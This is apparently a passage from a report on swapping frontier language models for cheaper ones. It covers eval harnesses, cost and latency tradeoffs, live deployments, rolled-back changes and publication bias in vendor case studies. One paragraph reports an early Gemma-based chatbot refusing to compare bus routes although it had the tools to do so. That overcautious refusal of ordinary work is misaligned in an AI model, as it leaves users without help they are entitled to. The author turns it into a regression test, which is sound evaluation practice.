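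Results are scarcest when a strong model writes both the instructions and the tests. Hugging Face's CUDA example has only three test cases, and an investor's account of a personal agent built this way gives no pass rates. Understanding Data describes a related method, in which a strong model repairs the program around Claude Haiku 4.5, but also reports no results. It states that the method needs inputs with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell a failure of the cheap model from a difficult input.

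*Building an eval harness for model selection and regression monitoring* (Butts, 2026) shows how a small team can use a strong model to help build tests without assuming it is always right. Butts, an independent developer, wanted to replace Google's Gemini in a chatbot about bus performance in California. Butts took patterns from Gemini's behaviour, such as which tool a question needs, then decided by hand what each correct response should contain. Butts also tested Gemini in the same way as any other model.

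Programs grade all 18 conversation turns, and a turn passes only if every check does. The bus data in the tests is invented, with distinctive numbers, so a plausible answer that ignores the data fails. Butts separately counts the turns that must not break, such as refusing off-topic requests. The harness can reject a model on its overall pass rate or its pass rate on these turns, so it works as a small gate, although each turn is worth 5.6 percentage points of the overall rate. One test came from a real failure, when an early version with the open-weight model Gemma refused to compare bus routes even though it had the tools to do so.

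### Small savings and long waits

A cheap model may need many more calls to match a strong one. slee-persis's *GVS5H* is a program that uses a small model as both manager and worker. The manager writes a plan and assigns one task at a time, and the two roles share only a few files. On 100 hard programming problems, this raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score from 84.2 to 93.0, while Claude Fable 5 scored 90.4 with a single call. A pass cost $5.76 with GVS5H and $61.11 with Fable 5.

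Bennett (2026), in *Is the cheap model good enough?*, tried the loop with Qwen3.8 Flash on problems from the same benchmark and compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, the model Bennett used every day. Bennett works for Arize, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI systems. The loop and Opus 5.5 wrote programs that passed hidden tests at similar rates, and the loop cost two cents less per solved problem. But the loop took a median of 37 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for Opus 5.5.

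If a programmer paid $30 an hour waits one extra minute, the delay costs 50 cents, 25 times the two-cent saving. Work that can run overnight avoids this cost, but the saving is still small compared with the time spent building and testing the loop. The saving also depends on which strong model the company would otherwise use. Compared with Fable 5, the loop seemed to save about 90% of the cost.

Escalation can produce a similarly small saving. *How to test agent cost-efficiency with Braintrust* (Hurley, 2026), a guide from another seller of evaluation tools, compares policies for handling support tickets. The cheapest model alone resolved about 68% to 70% of tickets. Escalating difficult tickets resolved about 93% and cost $135 for 10,000 tickets, while a frontier model alone resolved about 85% and cost $161.

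The $26 saved each month would take almost two years to repay $600 of building costs. The 800 additional tickets resolved are probably worth much more. Some of them may come from retrying or escalating tickets, and a frontier model might also do better with a second attempt.

Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, moved its routine tests of skills to a cheaper model and still uses a frontier model for close calls and release decisions. The cost of a typical test fell by a factor of 1.5, but the total bill fell by a factor of only 1.4 because some runs went on far too long.

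### Results from live use

The digital bank Revolut made one of the largest switches. It runs the open-weight GLM models on its own GPUs for about 2,000 engineers, keeps commercial frontier models for exceptions, and spends about a tenth of what it used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI. Its head of AI operations, David Abitbol, described the switch in a talk reported in AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026).

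When Revolut moved to GLM 5.1, coding time improved by roughly 60%, and the time from starting a feature to having it ready improved by roughly 70%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model, because Revolut had previously limited how many tokens engineers could use on Claude Code. Abitbol says that engineers who have to ration tokens save them for difficult coding. With cheap tokens, they could also use AI for email, documents and planning. The figures may therefore reflect the end of rationing more than the difference between the two models, and they do not measure code quality.

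An early trial can also make a self-hosted model look worse than it is. During Revolut's migration, engineers waited 14.26 seconds for the first piece of a response. After the team tuned the software, the wait fell to 1.68 seconds on the same 56 GPUs.

Before-and-after comparisons are even weaker when they are short. *Efficiencymaxxing*, by the AI company Adapt, reports that the average cost per turn fell by 83% when one employee switched from Anthropic's models to a mix of two OpenAI models. It compares one Monday and Tuesday with the three previous Mondays and Tuesdays. Adapt judged the loss of quality negligible using its own rubric. If the employee asked easier questions on the two days after the switch, the cost and quality would look better than they were.

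Backbase collected seven months of live data at a large US credit union, where FinRAG-12B replaced an older Backbase model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. Because the replacement was the larger model, the data don't show what happens when a company gives up GPT-4.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues sampled 3,297 customer questions. The share resolved without a person rose from 77.4% of 1,044 questions with the older model to 84.5% of 2,253 with FinRAG-12B, a much larger difference than chance would explain. Satisfaction rose by 3.4 points (95% interval: −2.5 to +9.3).

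Both models searched the same documents with the same software. But Katerenchuk and colleagues do not report assigning questions to the models at random, so a change in what customers asked could explain part of the rise. "Resolved" is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a customer who believes a wrong answer may never ask to speak to a person.

Random assignment solves the first of these problems. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) reports a two-week test that compared a trained version of the small Qwen3-8B with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on 10% of an online shopping service's traffic. With the small model, the value of goods sold was 5.07% higher (95% interval about 3.2% to 6.9%) and orders were 3.14% higher. But higher sales do not prove that the answers were more accurate, and a wholesaler's ledger has no equivalent of sales to measure.

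### Changes that companies took back

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub caught a loss of quality with this kind of test while combining three code-suggestion models into one. In an early trial, a model that already did two of the jobs took over the third, and programmers accepted fewer of its suggestions. GitHub then trained the model further on the kind of suggestion that had suffered. It did not compare the final system directly with the original three models, so small losses at successive steps could have added up.

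Anthropic learned of a similar problem from its customers. On March 4, 2026, it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium because the interface had seemed frozen while the model was thinking, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). This was a cheaper setting of the same model. Users complained that quality had fallen. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had told users the company would test a return to high effort for business customers, even though it would use more tokens and make them wait longer. Anthropic later restored the old default.

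Two other faults overlapped with this one. One was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added on April 16 and removed four days later because it made the coding worse. Anthropic says each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Its own evals and its staff's daily use did not initially reproduce the problems. A company with fewer users and a much smaller eval could miss a similar drop in quality for longer, so it is worth logging complaints by date and system version.

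### The cases side by side

None of these cases combines a skill and tests written by a strong model, a margin set in advance, a comparison with the strong model on unseen cases, and audits after the switch.

| Case | Comparison | Test | Main result | Part of the procedure covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Gibson and Elmalaha | Trained Gemma4-E2B and frontier models | 10,000 held-out examples | F1 of 0.902, on par with the best; about 1% of the cost | Comparison on unseen cases |
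| Arize, Bennett | Qwen3.8 Flash in a loop and Opus 5.5 | Programming problems with hidden tests | Similar pass rate; two cents cheaper; 37 minutes against 21 seconds | Traces, eval, cost per success |
| Banking benchmark, Nambiar | Models with adapted instructions and a frontier model | Held-out tasks at three budgets | Match reported at 7% of the inference cost | Fitted instructions, unseen cases, escalation |
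| Backbase test, Katerenchuk and colleagues | FinRAG-12B and GPT-4.1 | 258 questions, model judges | 6.21 against 5.72 out of 10; 2% to 5% of the cost | Comparison on unseen cases |
| Backbase in use, Katerenchuk and colleagues | FinRAG-12B and an older, smaller model | 3,297 customer questions | 7.1 points more resolved | Monitoring in use |
| Revolut, AI Engineer | GLM and commercial models | About 2,000 engineers, before and after | About a tenth of the bill; quality of code not measured | Use at scale, strong models for exceptions |
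| Salesforce, Salesforce | Trained GPT-OSS-20B and a frontier model | Number of cases not given | Accuracy on safety topics up from 95% to 99%; 55 times as fast | One step of a larger system |
| Shopping assistant, Spiral Scout | Haiku and Sonnet | 8 scenarios | 8 of 8 after repairs; a tenth of the token cost | Repairing instructions |

### Failures that nobody publishes

A company that tries a cheaper model but keeps the expensive one has saved no money and has little to announce. Published results can therefore make cheaper models look better than they are, even if every figure is accurate.

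Suppose 100 companies each test a cheaper model that is really 3 points worse than their strong one. Each uses 200 cases, and the two models disagree on 13% of them, as in the wholesaler's first test. By luck, the cheaper model will score at least as well as the strong one at about 14 companies. If only those 14 publish, the cheaper model will be ahead by about 1 point on average in the published results.

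Many of the publishers also have something to sell. Arize, Braintrust and Tessl sell tools for testing or building agents, Noeri sells specialised models, and Spiral Scout sells repair services. They can choose which tasks and clients to write about. Some still report inconvenient results, such as Bennett's 37 minutes, but a vendor has no reason to describe a client who gave up.

Outsiders are especially likely to miss failures in internal systems. Claude Code's problems became news because many outside customers used it every day and discussed what they saw. If a cheaper model entered wrong expense codes in one company's ledger, the company would probably correct the entries and go back to the old model without telling anyone.

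The wholesaler therefore can't estimate its own chance of success from the number of published successes. The reported savings on model use are probably less distorted than the reported quality, because a cheaper model usually reduces the bill whether or not its work is good enough. But those savings seldom account for the cost of developers' time, which the companies that gave up also had to pay.
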